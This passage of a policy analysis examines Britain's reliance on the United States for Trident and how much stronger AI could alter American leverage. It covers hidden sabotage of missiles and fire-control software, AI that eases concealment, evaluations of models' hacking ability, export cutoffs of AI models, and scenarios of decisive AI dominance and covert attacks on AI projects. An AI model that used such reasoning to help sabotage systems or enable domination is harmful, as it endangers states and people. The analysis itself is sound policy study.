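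Withholding these things would hurt Britain as well, particularly withholding intelligence, because Britain receives a great deal of it in return. But it would hurt the United States quickly, since an American bomber needs a runway immediately, while a British missile may not need an overhaul for five years. In a short crisis, Britain can therefore retaliate in this way faster than the United States can make Trident unusable, but Washington would have the advantage in a quarrel lasting several years.

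Kwong calls her findings preliminary and does not try to measure these benefits. The laboratories, the Navy and the intelligence agencies that benefit know what Britain contributes, but a president could overrule them. *Making the U.S.-UK Special Relationship Fit for Purpose*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants to strengthen the alliance, finds that the partnership has become less relevant to policymakers, especially American ones. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024) argues that politics, more than technical need, now drives the nuclear relationship. If so, the technical benefits would do little to restrain a president who had decided that Britain was no longer a friend.

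A president is unlikely to cut off Trident to win a dispute about something else. A cutoff would take effect slowly and could lose him bases he needed in the meantime, and tariffs would be easier to impose and lift. Delays, or a quiet reminder of who services the missiles, seem more plausible, especially if Washington wanted something small.

British bases would be less useful as a counter-threat if Britain promised them in advance. After the friction of recent crises, the Council on Geostrategy's *Burden sharing* recommended clearing Diego Garcia and the British bases on Cyprus for American use before a conflict starts. This would make the alliance work better in a war that both governments wanted to fight, but it would also prevent Starmer's successors from refusing the use of the bases in a war like the one against Iran.

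## What AI would add to Washington's means

People use "switching off" Trident to describe three different acts, and separating them helps show what much stronger AI would change. The first is overt withdrawal, such as delaying a shipment of spare parts, which requires no AI. The second is hidden degradation, which means making the system less reliable without Britain knowing. The third is defeat of the force, which means finding and destroying the submarines or stopping their missiles after launch.

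France is a good comparison because it builds its own submarines, missiles and warheads but would face the same American AI. If stronger AI threatened both forces equally, Britain's dependence would not explain the threat. Because Britain depends on the United States, American engineers write software that runs aboard its submarines, know the missile's design, handle the missiles at each overhaul, and keep records of each missile's age and history. The United States has none of this access or knowledge in France's case.

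France has not been entirely independent of the United States either. American officials secretly advised it on its missiles and warheads in the 1970s, and French equipment very probably contains American chips and commercial software. But France, unlike Britain, does not send its missiles to the US state of Georgia for servicing.

| Act | What the United States could do today | What much stronger AI might add | What exists only because Britain is a customer |
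|---|---|---|---|
| Overt withdrawal | Stop support at once, with most of the effect coming over years | Very little, except that AI becomes another thing to withhold | The whole threat to missiles and parts |
| Hidden degradation | Supply faulty equipment, in principle | Better concealment, with fewer people in the secret | An easy way in, through software, parts and overhauls |
| Defeat of the force | Hunt for submarines, with no assurance of finding them | Better searching and better missile defence | Detailed knowledge of the missile |

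### Withdrawing support

Stronger AI would not make an overt withdrawal work any faster, because it would not change how quickly the missiles age. It might improve Washington's forecast of when Britain would run short of missiles, but a few analysts with a spreadsheet could do most of that forecasting now. The US Navy knows the service history of the missiles it hands over, so it could make a much better estimate than Russia could.

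AI itself is something new that Washington can withhold. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a closely related model with stronger hacking abilities, for selected customers. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. American officials feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards and reach Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic disabled both models for everybody to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) described the order as unprecedented.

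Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption. One source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of it, and officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

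British users therefore lost the models within hours and waited 18 days to get them back, even though Britain is an ally. French users lost them too. This kind of dependence is separate from the Polaris Sales Agreement, but it could extend to Trident if the navy or the Atomic Weapons Establishment came to rely on an American model for maintenance. Washington could then withdraw the model in an evening.

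### The argument about hidden degradation

There is no public evidence that the United States has ever sabotaged a British missile. The fear that it might do so rests on five premises:

1. American staff supply or service equipment that Britain cannot completely check.
2. They could introduce a fault that would pass British checks and test flights but spoil a real launch.
3. The fault would harm the British force and spare the American one.
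4. Everyone who knew about it would keep quiet for as long as it had to last.
5. A president would think the result worth the risk of discovery.

Britain clearly cannot check everything in the missile, because it has no plant to overhaul one. It is less clear how much of the fire-control system Britain can check, since the government has not disclosed how far its engineers can examine the software. But a British officer may watch American inspections of the missiles, and the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which must answer for the warhead's safety, has good reason to test American parts before fitting them.

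Test flights would catch some faults. Suppose a fault that shows up in flight affects one missile in ten. The Americans launch about five test missiles a year, so they would have a 41% chance of launching a faulty one within a year and a 93% chance within five years (1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93). British tests are too rare to add much. Test flights reveal less about equipment that only British submarines or warheads carry.

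Britain's failed tests of 2016 and 2024 are weak evidence of sabotage, because a saboteur would want the missiles to work in tests and fail only in war. A missile that drops into the sea in front of the defence secretary leads to the kind of investigation a saboteur would need to avoid.

Britain's best safeguard is that both navies draw their missiles from a shared stock at Kings Bay. If someone secretly sabotaged a fifth of that stock and each navy drew from it at random, a British submarine with eight missiles would carry 1.6 sabotaged ones on average, and an American submarine with 20 would carry four. To sabotage half of Britain's missiles this way, the United States would have to sabotage half of its own, and it has far more targets to cover.

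This safeguard depends on the draw being random. Lord West's account of officers picking "that one and that one" suggests the British have a real choice, but they choose from whatever the Americans say is ready. American staff also keep the records of which missile went where. Someone who controlled both the selection on offer and the records could in principle steer particular missiles towards British submarines, though those missiles would later come back to Georgia and could end up in an American submarine.

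The shared stock also doesn't protect equipment outside the missile. Each British submarine has its own fire-control system, and an American contractor does some engineering work unique to the British version. The US Navy relies on closely related software, so its engineers would have to confine any fault to the British version. That is easier than making a missile fail for only one navy. The fire-control system and the American parts in the warhead are therefore more plausible places for hidden degradation than the missile, which gets most of the public attention.

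Keeping a deliberate fault in Trident secret would be hard today. Engineers would have to create the fault, managers would have to approve the work or overlook it, and inspectors would have to pass it, while British staff worked alongside some of them. Much stronger AI could make secrecy easier, because a model that could write and check the altered software would replace some of the people who might talk. Somebody would still have to get the change through a process designed to catch unapproved changes.

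If Britain discovered that the United States had planted the fault, Britain and the other countries that fly the F-35 would have little reason to trust any American equipment again. The US Navy would have to search its own submarines in case the fault had spread to them. Russia or China might also find the fault first and learn something about how to disable American missiles as well as British ones.

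A secret fault would also leave the deterrent working in one sense, because Moscow would not know about it and would go on fearing British retaliation. The fault would matter only if Britain fired or the secret got out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent's covert cyberattacks had already compromised it. Even without a fault, British ministers might lose confidence in a working missile if AI made undetectable tampering seem easy.

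### Isolated systems and the French case

A submarine on patrol has no connection to the internet, which protects it well against outsiders but much less well against a supplier whose software the British install themselves. Isolation therefore protects France better than Britain, because American hackers would have to find a way into French systems and then understand software they had never seen.

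Stronger AI would help them with the second of these tasks more than the first. A model that can analyse unfamiliar software is most useful to someone without documents, and the US Navy already has the documents and a working copy of Britain's software. AI might therefore help America more against France than against Britain, although France starts from a much safer position. As AI improves, American knowledge of the design should do less to distinguish Britain's exposure from that of other countries, and physical access through deliveries and overhauls should become more important.

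Public tests so far support this emphasis on access. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview attempt a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

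But the institute had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no defenders. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which involved industrial control equipment and was closer to a weapon system than an office network is. A later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

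### Inspectors and intruders

AI that is good at attacking software should also be good at checking it. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but considered it too dangerous for general release. Instead, the company gave the model to chosen organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an American research group's review of the public evidence, treats finding security flaws and exploiting them separately. It combined about fifteen sets of tests of exploitation and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). A month earlier, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) had reported outside tests suggesting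 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as strong. Epoch AI found that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was clearly behind, and explained that some earlier comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy to separate the two models.

The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Twenty-one notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May, but Project Glasswing had also given its members a lot of money to look for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, widely used software that people and other AI tools had already searched very thoroughly, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better at finding flaws than earlier tools.

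For Trident, this evidence mildly favours British inspectors over a supplier who wanted to degrade their equipment. Exploitation is the skill that improved most, and it matters most to an outsider trying to break in, which a supplier would not need to do. Inspectors would benefit from any improvement in finding flaws and from fewer false alarms, which Epoch AI considers one of the model's real advantages. Anthony Grieco, the security chief at the American network company Cisco, similarly said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that the model could scan vast amounts of code much faster and help experienced staff concentrate on the most pressing risks.

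However, these results concern accidental flaws, and a deliberate one would be harder to find. Before delivery, an American agency could test whether the best available model detected the flaw, and that model might be better than any the British had. But Britain could keep a copy of all the software it received and re-examine it whenever a better model appeared, so the models of 2030 might find a flaw that those of 2026 had missed. A president who cared about discovery would have to take these later inspections into account.

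All this assumes that Britain has the software in a form it can examine, enough skilled people, and a good model. If it lacks any of these, American progress in AI will help the intruder more than it helps Britain. Early users of Mythos Preview still needed experts to direct it and check its results, according to Axios. AI would also help less with inspecting physical parts, which somebody has to take apart or test.

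### British access to the best models

British bodies had some access to the Mythos models in the spring. The AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and helped Anthropic look for ways round the safeguards before Fable 5 came out in June. That month BT became the first British company to join Project Glasswing publicly (Hale, 2026, *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing*). Neither government has said whether the Royal Navy or the Atomic Weapons Establishment has used such a model on Trident.

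The institute's access then got worse. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first, although similar American organisations had been able to. Drawing on the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports from later in September that the institute would not get new models from either company. The institute has no legal power to demand access and relies on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

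The White House has also influenced who gets models from other companies. It persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT 5.6 to a handful of American organisations the White House had approved, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats access to advanced models as a national security matter, and argues that outside testers will need greater access as the models become more sophisticated.

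Testing a model for dangers is also different from using it to inspect secret software. British engineers could hardly send Trident's code to a company's servers, so they would need a model they could run on their own isolated computers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would allow this. Epoch AI cites a start-up's claim that even some small ones can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. The best open-weight models are Chinese. Using one to check American nuclear software for British submarines would be awkward, but on an isolated machine it might be safer than it sounds.

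### Finding the submarines and stopping the missiles

Ballistic missile submarines are hard to find even at close range. In February 2009 HMS Vanguard and the French submarine Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

An attacker has to know where a submarine is when the weapon arrives, and a sighting soon goes out of date. After a day, a boat moving at only 5 knots could be anywhere within 120 nautical miles of where it was seen, an area of about 155,000 square kilometres, larger than England.

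Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, write that AI might sift large amounts of data for signs of a submarine and steer uncrewed vessels that follow one for long periods. They caution that a disarming strike would need this information in real time. They also note that false data can fool neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, into confident mistakes, so a navy trying to hide its submarines might be able to mislead an AI searching for them. AI has improved enormously since 2019, but even an excellent program would still need sensors to pick up some sign of the submarine.

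Specialists disagree about whether much stronger AI would overcome these problems. Rendall and his co-authors report fears that it could locate submarines or enable a missile defence to stop every warhead. But they also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures, and other analysts who think espionage would soon spread any advantage to rivals.

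A missile defence that stops every warhead is very hard to achieve. Suppose a British submarine fired 40 warheads and a defence had a 95% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average two would get through, and the defence would stop all 40 only 13% of the time (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13). To have a 90% chance of stopping all of them, it would need to stop each one 99.7% of the time. Today's American defences against long-range missiles have only a few dozen interceptors and are meant to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea.

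Britain's dependence gives Washington an advantage in missile defence. The missile and the aeroshell are American, so American engineers know how a British missile would fly and how it would appear on their radars. For a French missile, they would have to rely mainly on watching tests from a distance. AI could also help to close that gap in knowledge.

Britain's dependence on the United States matters less for whether the Americans could find its submarines, because Britain builds them and British crews decide how to hide them. The submarines regularly visit Kings Bay, though, which may give the US Navy better knowledge of them than it has of French ones. Plesch claims that the Americans know roughly where the British submarines patrol. That would make the difference larger, but the evidence for the claim is weak.

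Britain is vulnerable mainly because it usually has only one submarine on patrol. France has a similar problem, though its aircraft provide a partial backup, while Russia has land-based missiles, bombers and a larger submarine fleet. Better submarine detection could therefore threaten Britain long before it gave the United States a decisive advantage over every other country. This would be true even if Britain built its own missiles.

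### How far the American lead is from a decisive one

The present American lead in AI is nowhere near decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that AI would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it both undermined other countries' nuclear deterrents and brought a sudden leap in military power, because rivals could match a gradual improvement. No public evidence suggests that American AI has done either.

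The measured lead is several months. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models, had hacking abilities similar to those of the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it has narrowed. A few months' lead in hacking can do a lot of harm to unprepared companies, but it does not reveal where a submarine is. A country that wanted to turn the lead into better sensors, uncrewed vessels or interceptors would also have to build them, which takes years.

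These figures cover only models that outsiders have been able to test, and American companies may have better ones. Patell and Guest describe how a small lead could compound if AI helped to develop the next generation of AI, though they cite an analysis that finds that even sole possession of powerful AI would be unlikely to give a country a decisive advantage. Rivals may also misjudge the gap, because nobody can count AI capabilities as they can count missile silos in satellite images. If the American lead began to grow quickly, Britain might be slow to find out, because the institute that measures the lead can test only the models that American companies choose to share.

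## How a decisive American advantage would change the bargain

Today's American lead in AI has not changed what Britain and the United States get from each other over Trident, but a much larger lead might. The argument that this would leave Britain worse off has three premises and a conclusion, each followed by the kind of support it has in brackets.

1. Nuclear weapons give a middle power, a state with real weight that cannot match the United States or China, a last guarantee that no other state can dictate to it. (Theory, with some history behind it.)
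2. Britain's guarantee depends on American goodwill. (Good evidence, over a period of years.)
3. A decisive AI advantage would reduce what Washington needs from Britain and increase what it can demand. (A forecast about something that has never existed.)
4. Britain's guarantee would therefore be weakest against the state best able to dictate to it. (This follows if the premises hold.)

### What the guarantee covers

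Nuclear-armed states are still often coerced, and sometimes attacked. Britain already had atomic bombs when American financial pressure forced it out of Suez. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 while British Polaris submarines were on patrol. A threat to destroy cities is believable only when something comparable is at stake, so nuclear weapons deter conquest and very little else. Even their effect on conquest is hard to prove from history, because few states have tried to conquer a nuclear-armed country.

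*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of AI-based superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals even though their nuclear forces still worked, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecked their infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could defeat the nuclear forces too. Britain's guarantee would be very valuable if the United States had only subnuclear dominance, because little else would restrain it. With a strategic monopoly, the United States could defeat both the British and French forces, no matter who serviced the British missiles.

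Britain's dependence therefore matters most when the American lead is large but incomplete. In the earlier example of leverage, a 2% chance of a £50 billion loss justified concessions costing up to £1 billion. If a large American lead raised the chance to 20%, the figure would be £10 billion. But if the lead grew until the Americans could find and sink British submarines anyway, the force might be worth only £5 billion to Britain. Even certain withdrawal would then justify a concession of no more than £5 billion. (These numbers are invented, and the argument needs only the rise and fall.)

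### A slow lever and a patient state

Britain depends on Washington's willingness to service the missiles more than on its goodwill, because Washington might keep servicing them purely out of self-interest. If it stopped, British patrols could probably continue for two to five years. In an ordinary quarrel, the president who started it might leave office before the patrols had to end.

The delay would protect Britain much less if the United States had a decisive advantage, because such an advantage is lasting by definition. Washington could stop servicing the missiles, wait six years, and then make its demand. The evidence that American presidents leave Trident alone is of limited help here, because it all comes from a period when they had powerful rivals and wanted allies.

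### What Washington would still need

AI could most easily replace the work of British specialists who help the United States, such as the scientists who check American warhead designs and some intelligence analysts. British territory would be harder to replace. An aircraft flown by AI still needs a runway, and Diego Garcia and the radar at Fylingdales are valuable because of where they are. Longer-range weapons might eventually make such places less important, but Washington would have to build those weapons first.

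AI could also give Washington new reasons to want British help. Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI developers, has its headquarters in London. Rivals might also attack while the American lead was still growing, to stop it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among the dangers of a race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. An American government facing that danger would want Britain's bases and early-warning radars more than usual. Britain's bargaining position might therefore be strongest just before the United States gained a decisive advantage, though British ministers would struggle to recognise the moment.

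Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of such a race could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, other countries might hold out together and eventually catch up, and Washington would still need partners. The premise that Washington would need Britain less is therefore almost true by definition if the American advantage is fully decisive, but a matter of degree if the advantage is smaller.

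### Does it matter whose missiles they are?

One objection is that Britain never meant its nuclear force to deter Washington, which is true. British planners have aimed at Moscow. Even France, which was far more suspicious of the Americans, only briefly considered other targets. In 1967 the head of the French armed forces, Charles Ailleret, proposed a force that could strike in any direction, but his successor soon returned to planning against the Soviet Union.

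However, a country that can protect itself from Russia can refuse an American demand without worrying about who will protect it afterwards, so the argument does not require Britain to threaten the United States. This reasoning was much of de Gaulle's case for a French nuclear force, and some British politicians now accept it. Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Deterrent* records an exchange in February 2026 in which an MP told the defence minister Luke Pollard that Washington's national security strategy had "fully vindicated" de Gaulle's suspicions. Pollard had just restated the government's usual position on operational independence, which did not address the point.

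A harder objection to answer is that a dominant America would have so many stronger ways to pressure Britain that it would never need to refuse to service Trident. The usual reply is that refusing takes little effort, looks lawful and involves no force. Officials would only have to decide that a transfer no longer served American security, as the 1958 treaty allows, or that Kings Bay had no room in its schedule. Other countries would find it hard to call this an attack. Even a government that could crush Britain might therefore prefer it to harsher measures.

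This reply is a good answer to the suggestion that Washington would use force or sabotage instead. It is a much weaker answer to the suggestion that Washington would cut off American AI, which would also be easy, look lawful and take effect within hours.

### Britain's other American supplier

In June 2026, a US government order cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Anthropic says the letter conveying the order gave no specific details of the government's security concern. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns that such controls may also apply to future models. The controls can also cover automated agents and company software that pass data to a restricted model. A British customer could therefore lose part of an American software product even if it had never dealt with the company that made the model.

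Washington has similar powers over chips and cloud computing. Dame Chi Onwurah told MPs in March 2026 that the United States could put British companies on its "entity list" and immediately cut them off from cloud services and software, according to Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026). But the United States has used the list mainly against companies in countries such as China and Russia.

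Britain's armed forces are also buying American software. The Ministry of Defence gave Palantir, an American data company, a £240 million contract without a competitive tender. The Week's *Palantir's growing influence on the British state* reports that the deal renewed the debate about dependence on American technology. The UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation* describes work with Palantir worth up to £750 million over five years, including software that combines sensitive information and quickly produces a plan for attacking a target. No public evidence connects this software with Trident, whose targeting arrangements are much older.

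In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* (2026), a Chatham House article, Phil Tinline writes that the United States offers the most advanced defence technology "at the expense of sovereignty", but that Britain can develop its own AI without giving up its autonomy or the alliance. ("Kill switch" can also mean a government's power to shut down dangerous AI at home. Ministers rejected calls for that in September, as Hale reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026).) George Williamson, the new head of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, takes a similar view. In Stan's *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (2026), he says that Britain should have some AI it can use without anyone's permission. He suggests smaller, nationally owned models, because the institute cannot match the budgets of the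 big AI companies.

The government's best-known remedy is the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. In November the fund helped finance Agon, a British company that makes autonomous defence systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026). Investments like this could give Britain useful weapons that Washington cannot switch off. But £500 million is less than the possible value of the Palantir partnership, and about a sixtieth of the £31 billion that American technology companies promised to invest in Britain in 2025. The money does not always buy independence either. Darling's *Who owns the future?* (2026) found that more than a third of the companies backed by the government's flagship AI fund were American-owned. *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025), from Cambridge's Bennett School, warned that public spending on AI can entrench the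 dependencies it is meant to reduce.

### Two dependencies on one supplier

Whether relying on one country for both missiles and AI is worse than relying on two depends on how much worse it is to lose both at once. Suppose Britain bought missiles from one country and AI from another, and each had an independent 5% chance of cutting it off in a given decade. Britain would have a 9.75% chance of losing at least one of them, but only a 0.25% chance of losing both. If both came from the same country, and a single quarrel would end both supplies, the chance of losing at least one would fall to 5%, but the chance of losing both would also be 5%.

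The average number of losses is the same with one supplier or two. If the two losses are equally bad, a single supplier is worse only if losing both is more than twice as bad as losing one.

There is a good argument that a decisive AI advantage would strengthen the leverage America already has through Trident. Britain would want the best available AI to inspect American software for hidden faults and to help its engineers design a replacement missile. If it lost that AI along with missile support, it would have to do the same work more slowly while its submarine force deteriorated. The two threats also complement each other, because an AI cut-off would hurt Britain within days but leave it able to defend itself, whereas a Trident cut-off would take years to have its effect but would remove Britain's defence of last resort.

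If the threat of losing American AI were enough to make Britain give in, threatening Trident as well would gain Washington nothing.

The evidence on whether the United States would withdraw AI access and Trident support together is thin and mixed. Washington's treatment of Ukraine in March 2025 shows that one quarrel can end several kinds of help. But when Britain lost Anthropic's models in June 2026, there was no public sign of any interruption to Trident support. If a quarrel lasted long enough for Britain to need a new missile, the two dependencies together would probably do more harm than the sum of each alone. In a shorter quarrel, nearly all the harm would come from the AI dependence.

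### Washington wants a change in British AI policy

Britain could use its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to press for binding limits on advanced AI, and a dominant United States could tell it to stop. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to secure global guardrails, but adds that Britain needs the support of the United States and China.

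The United States already puts pressure on British technology policy. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes a long dispute over Britain's online safety rules and its 2% tax on the revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. The United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Keir Starmer's government came close to cutting the British tax, and in August Andy Burnham's government said it was willing to discuss it, apparently with a view to replacing it once a global solution exists. The tax is still in place, so Washington has so far won only a willingness to discuss it. It has done this through tariff threats, with no public mention of Trident.

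In the G20 case, Britain's dependence on American missiles would make little difference at first, because tariffs and AI restrictions would hurt sooner. It would matter if Britain endured those and still refused, because American pressure over Trident would then be an obvious next step. Ministers would know this when they first decided whether to refuse.

The threat is limited, though, because Washington could at worst leave Britain without nuclear weapons by withdrawing support for Trident. Canada already has none and could take the same position on AI. Britain would find being without them more painful, because it has planned its defence around having them, but it would not be helpless.

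Britain could also seek a joint position with other middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that they increasingly see the need to cooperate. Washington would then have to put pressure on several governments, but Britain would be an attractive first target because it is the only one whose nuclear missiles are serviced in the United States. A former British defence secretary, writing for RUSI, argues that Britain's AI sovereignty depends on prohibiting superintelligent AI. An effective ban would prevent a decisive advantage, but it would need the consent of the United States, which in this example is refusing much milder limits.

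### Washington stays out of a crisis with Russia

Suppose Britain and Russia are close to war, perhaps over attacks on undersea cables, and a dominant United States declares itself neutral. Russia's leaders would wonder whether anyone will keep supporting Britain's missiles.

For the first few weeks this should make little difference. The submarine on patrol could fire without American help, and a rational Russian government would hold back as long as

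*r* × *H* > *G*

where *r* is the chance of British retaliation, *H* is the harm it would do, and *G* is what Russia hopes to gain. If the Russian leadership thought that losing Moscow would be 100 times as bad as winning the crisis would be good, any chance of retaliation above 1% should deter it. Doubts about spare parts would not bring the chance down to 1%. Moscow would have more reason to ask whether a prime minister would really fire over some cables, and it could ask the same about a French president.

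In a long confrontation, Britain's dependence on the United States would give Moscow a rough idea of how long to wait. Russia could avoid a direct attack, keep up the pressure, and see whether British patrols began to fail after two to five years. It could plausibly wait that long, since its full-scale war against Ukraine had already lasted three years by early 2025.

If the crisis became a war and the United States stayed neutral, Washington would have a legal reason to stop helping Britain. A Hague convention of 1907 forbids neutral governments from supplying a country at war with warships, ammunition or other war material. The rule has little force now, since many governments have armed Ukraine without joining the war, but an administration looking for a justification could cite it.

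A decisive American advantage would also change how Moscow interpreted American neutrality. Today a president might stay out because defending Britain could lead to the destruction of American cities. A dominant United States could defend Britain at little risk, so if it stayed out, Moscow would conclude that Washington had chosen not to defend Britain. Moscow might also suspect that the Americans had tampered with British missiles, or hope that they would reveal how many still worked. These beliefs could weaken deterrence even if they were false, and they would be less likely to arise about French missiles.

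Russia might still be deterred from attacking Britain, because it could not be sure that a dominant America would stay neutral, and risking war with such a power would be reckless. All of this is reasoning about how governments would behave, with no real case to check it against.

### Washington offers guarantees

In the friendliest case, a dominant United States promises to service British missiles indefinitely and to protect Britain with defences that stop almost every Russian warhead. Britain's dependence on the United States for Trident might then seem to matter little, because Britain would hardly need a nuclear force against Russia.

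This view has some historical support. Canada and Japan have lived under American protection for generations without nuclear weapons, and both have kept their own laws and disagreed with Washington on many subjects. A dominant America might allow its allies the same freedom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a liberal democracy in that position might avoid interfering much with other states, or might instead spread and entrench liberal democracy. Even if Britain already shared that aim, it could object to a great deal of American interference.

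However, American protection would depend on the same goodwill as American servicing of Trident, and it could end more suddenly. If Washington switched off a missile defence system, Britain would be exposed that day, whereas Trident would keep working for several years without American servicing. A British government might therefore want to keep Trident as insurance against a change of mind in Washington, though that insurance would also depend on Washington. France could accept the same protection and keep a nuclear force that did not depend on the United States.

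What Britain would need most is some reason to believe that the guarantees would survive the next election.

### Promises from a state that no longer needs to keep them

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest address the general form of this problem, which is how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. One difficulty they identify is that how a state behaves while others can resist it may reveal little about how it will behave once they cannot. Another is that both its leaders and their aims can change. Britain's experience illustrates the first difficulty. The United States has supported Britain's nuclear force fairly reliably since 1958, but throughout that time it had reasons to want a strong Britain.

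They consider several ways to make a promise believable.

A public commitment puts a government's reputation at stake, as the 1963 sales agreement already does for Trident. But reputation restrains a state mainly because the state will need other states' cooperation later, and a dominant state might not need that cooperation.

Spending money now to show good intentions does even less. An aggressive government would gain more from being trusted than a peaceful one would, so it would spend the same amount and break its word later.

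A deposit is more promising. The United States would hand over something valuable and get it back only if it kept its promise. This gives even an aggressive government a reason to comply, provided that the deposit is worth more than what it could gain by breaking the promise. If the gain is lasting control over other countries, it is hard to think of a large enough deposit.

The most ambitious approach is to make domination impossible. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. The system would then refuse to help attack another state's independence. Patell and Guest acknowledge three obstacles. Nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Other countries would struggle to confirm that the United States had no secret system without the rule. And because AI helps to develop its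 own successors, the rule would have to survive in every new generation.

They think several measures together might still provide enough reassurance, especially while other governments are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible. They support this with theory and formal models because no state has ever tried it.

The scheme fits Britain awkwardly. It calls for the United States to reassure its adversaries because a frightened adversary might start a war, which would be a disaster for Americans too. Britain is not going to attack the United States, so Washington has much less reason to reassure it. The scheme also defines restraint as not threatening another country's survival, and the United States could keep that promise while letting Trident run down.

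A sovereignty rule in every American AI system would protect Britain along with everyone else. For Trident, missiles and spare parts already in Scotland would reassure Britain more than any promise, because a later president could not easily take them back.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an alternative to relying on promises. They argue that states can deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, through covert cyberattacks that spoil the training of new models or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. The approach is attractive to a middle power because sabotage happens before any state has a decisive advantage, while other countries can still resist.

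Britain would be badly placed to threaten sabotage itself. GCHQ may well have the skill to disrupt an American AI project, but it works so closely with its American counterpart that it would struggle to hide the operation. If the Americans found out, they could end their support for Trident at once, and hardly anyone would blame them. A physical attack is barely imaginable, and Britain's Tomahawk cruise missiles are American too. A state that threatens sabotage also needs something to discourage retaliation, ultimately its nuclear weapons. Britain would be relying on missiles serviced by the country it was threatening, a problem that China and Russia do not have.

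If fear of Chinese sabotage stopped the United States from seeking a strategic monopoly, Britain would keep its bargaining power without making any threat itself. British ministers could hardly admit that they were relying on China to preserve Britain's independence from the United States. Britain would also be at risk, because an attacker might choose American-owned data centres on British soil as a less dangerous target than those in the United States. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend putting AI infrastructure far from population centres, which is harder in densely populated England than in much of the United States.

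## Ways to reduce the dependence, and whether they would come in time

Britain could try to become less dependent before any American advantage became decisive. Its options range from keeping more missiles in Scotland, which might take a year or two, to building its own ballistic missile, which would probably take until the 2040s. Only the slow options could eventually do without American cooperation.

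The fullest official study of times and costs is the Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013). The Conservative-Liberal Democrat coalition commissioned it to see whether Britain could maintain a deterrent without replacing its submarines like for like. Its estimates are now thirteen years old, and officials made them without consulting industry because the subject was too secret. They also assumed that any ballistic missile would be the Trident II D5, so the review gives no cost or date for a British one.

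### Keeping more missiles and spares in Britain

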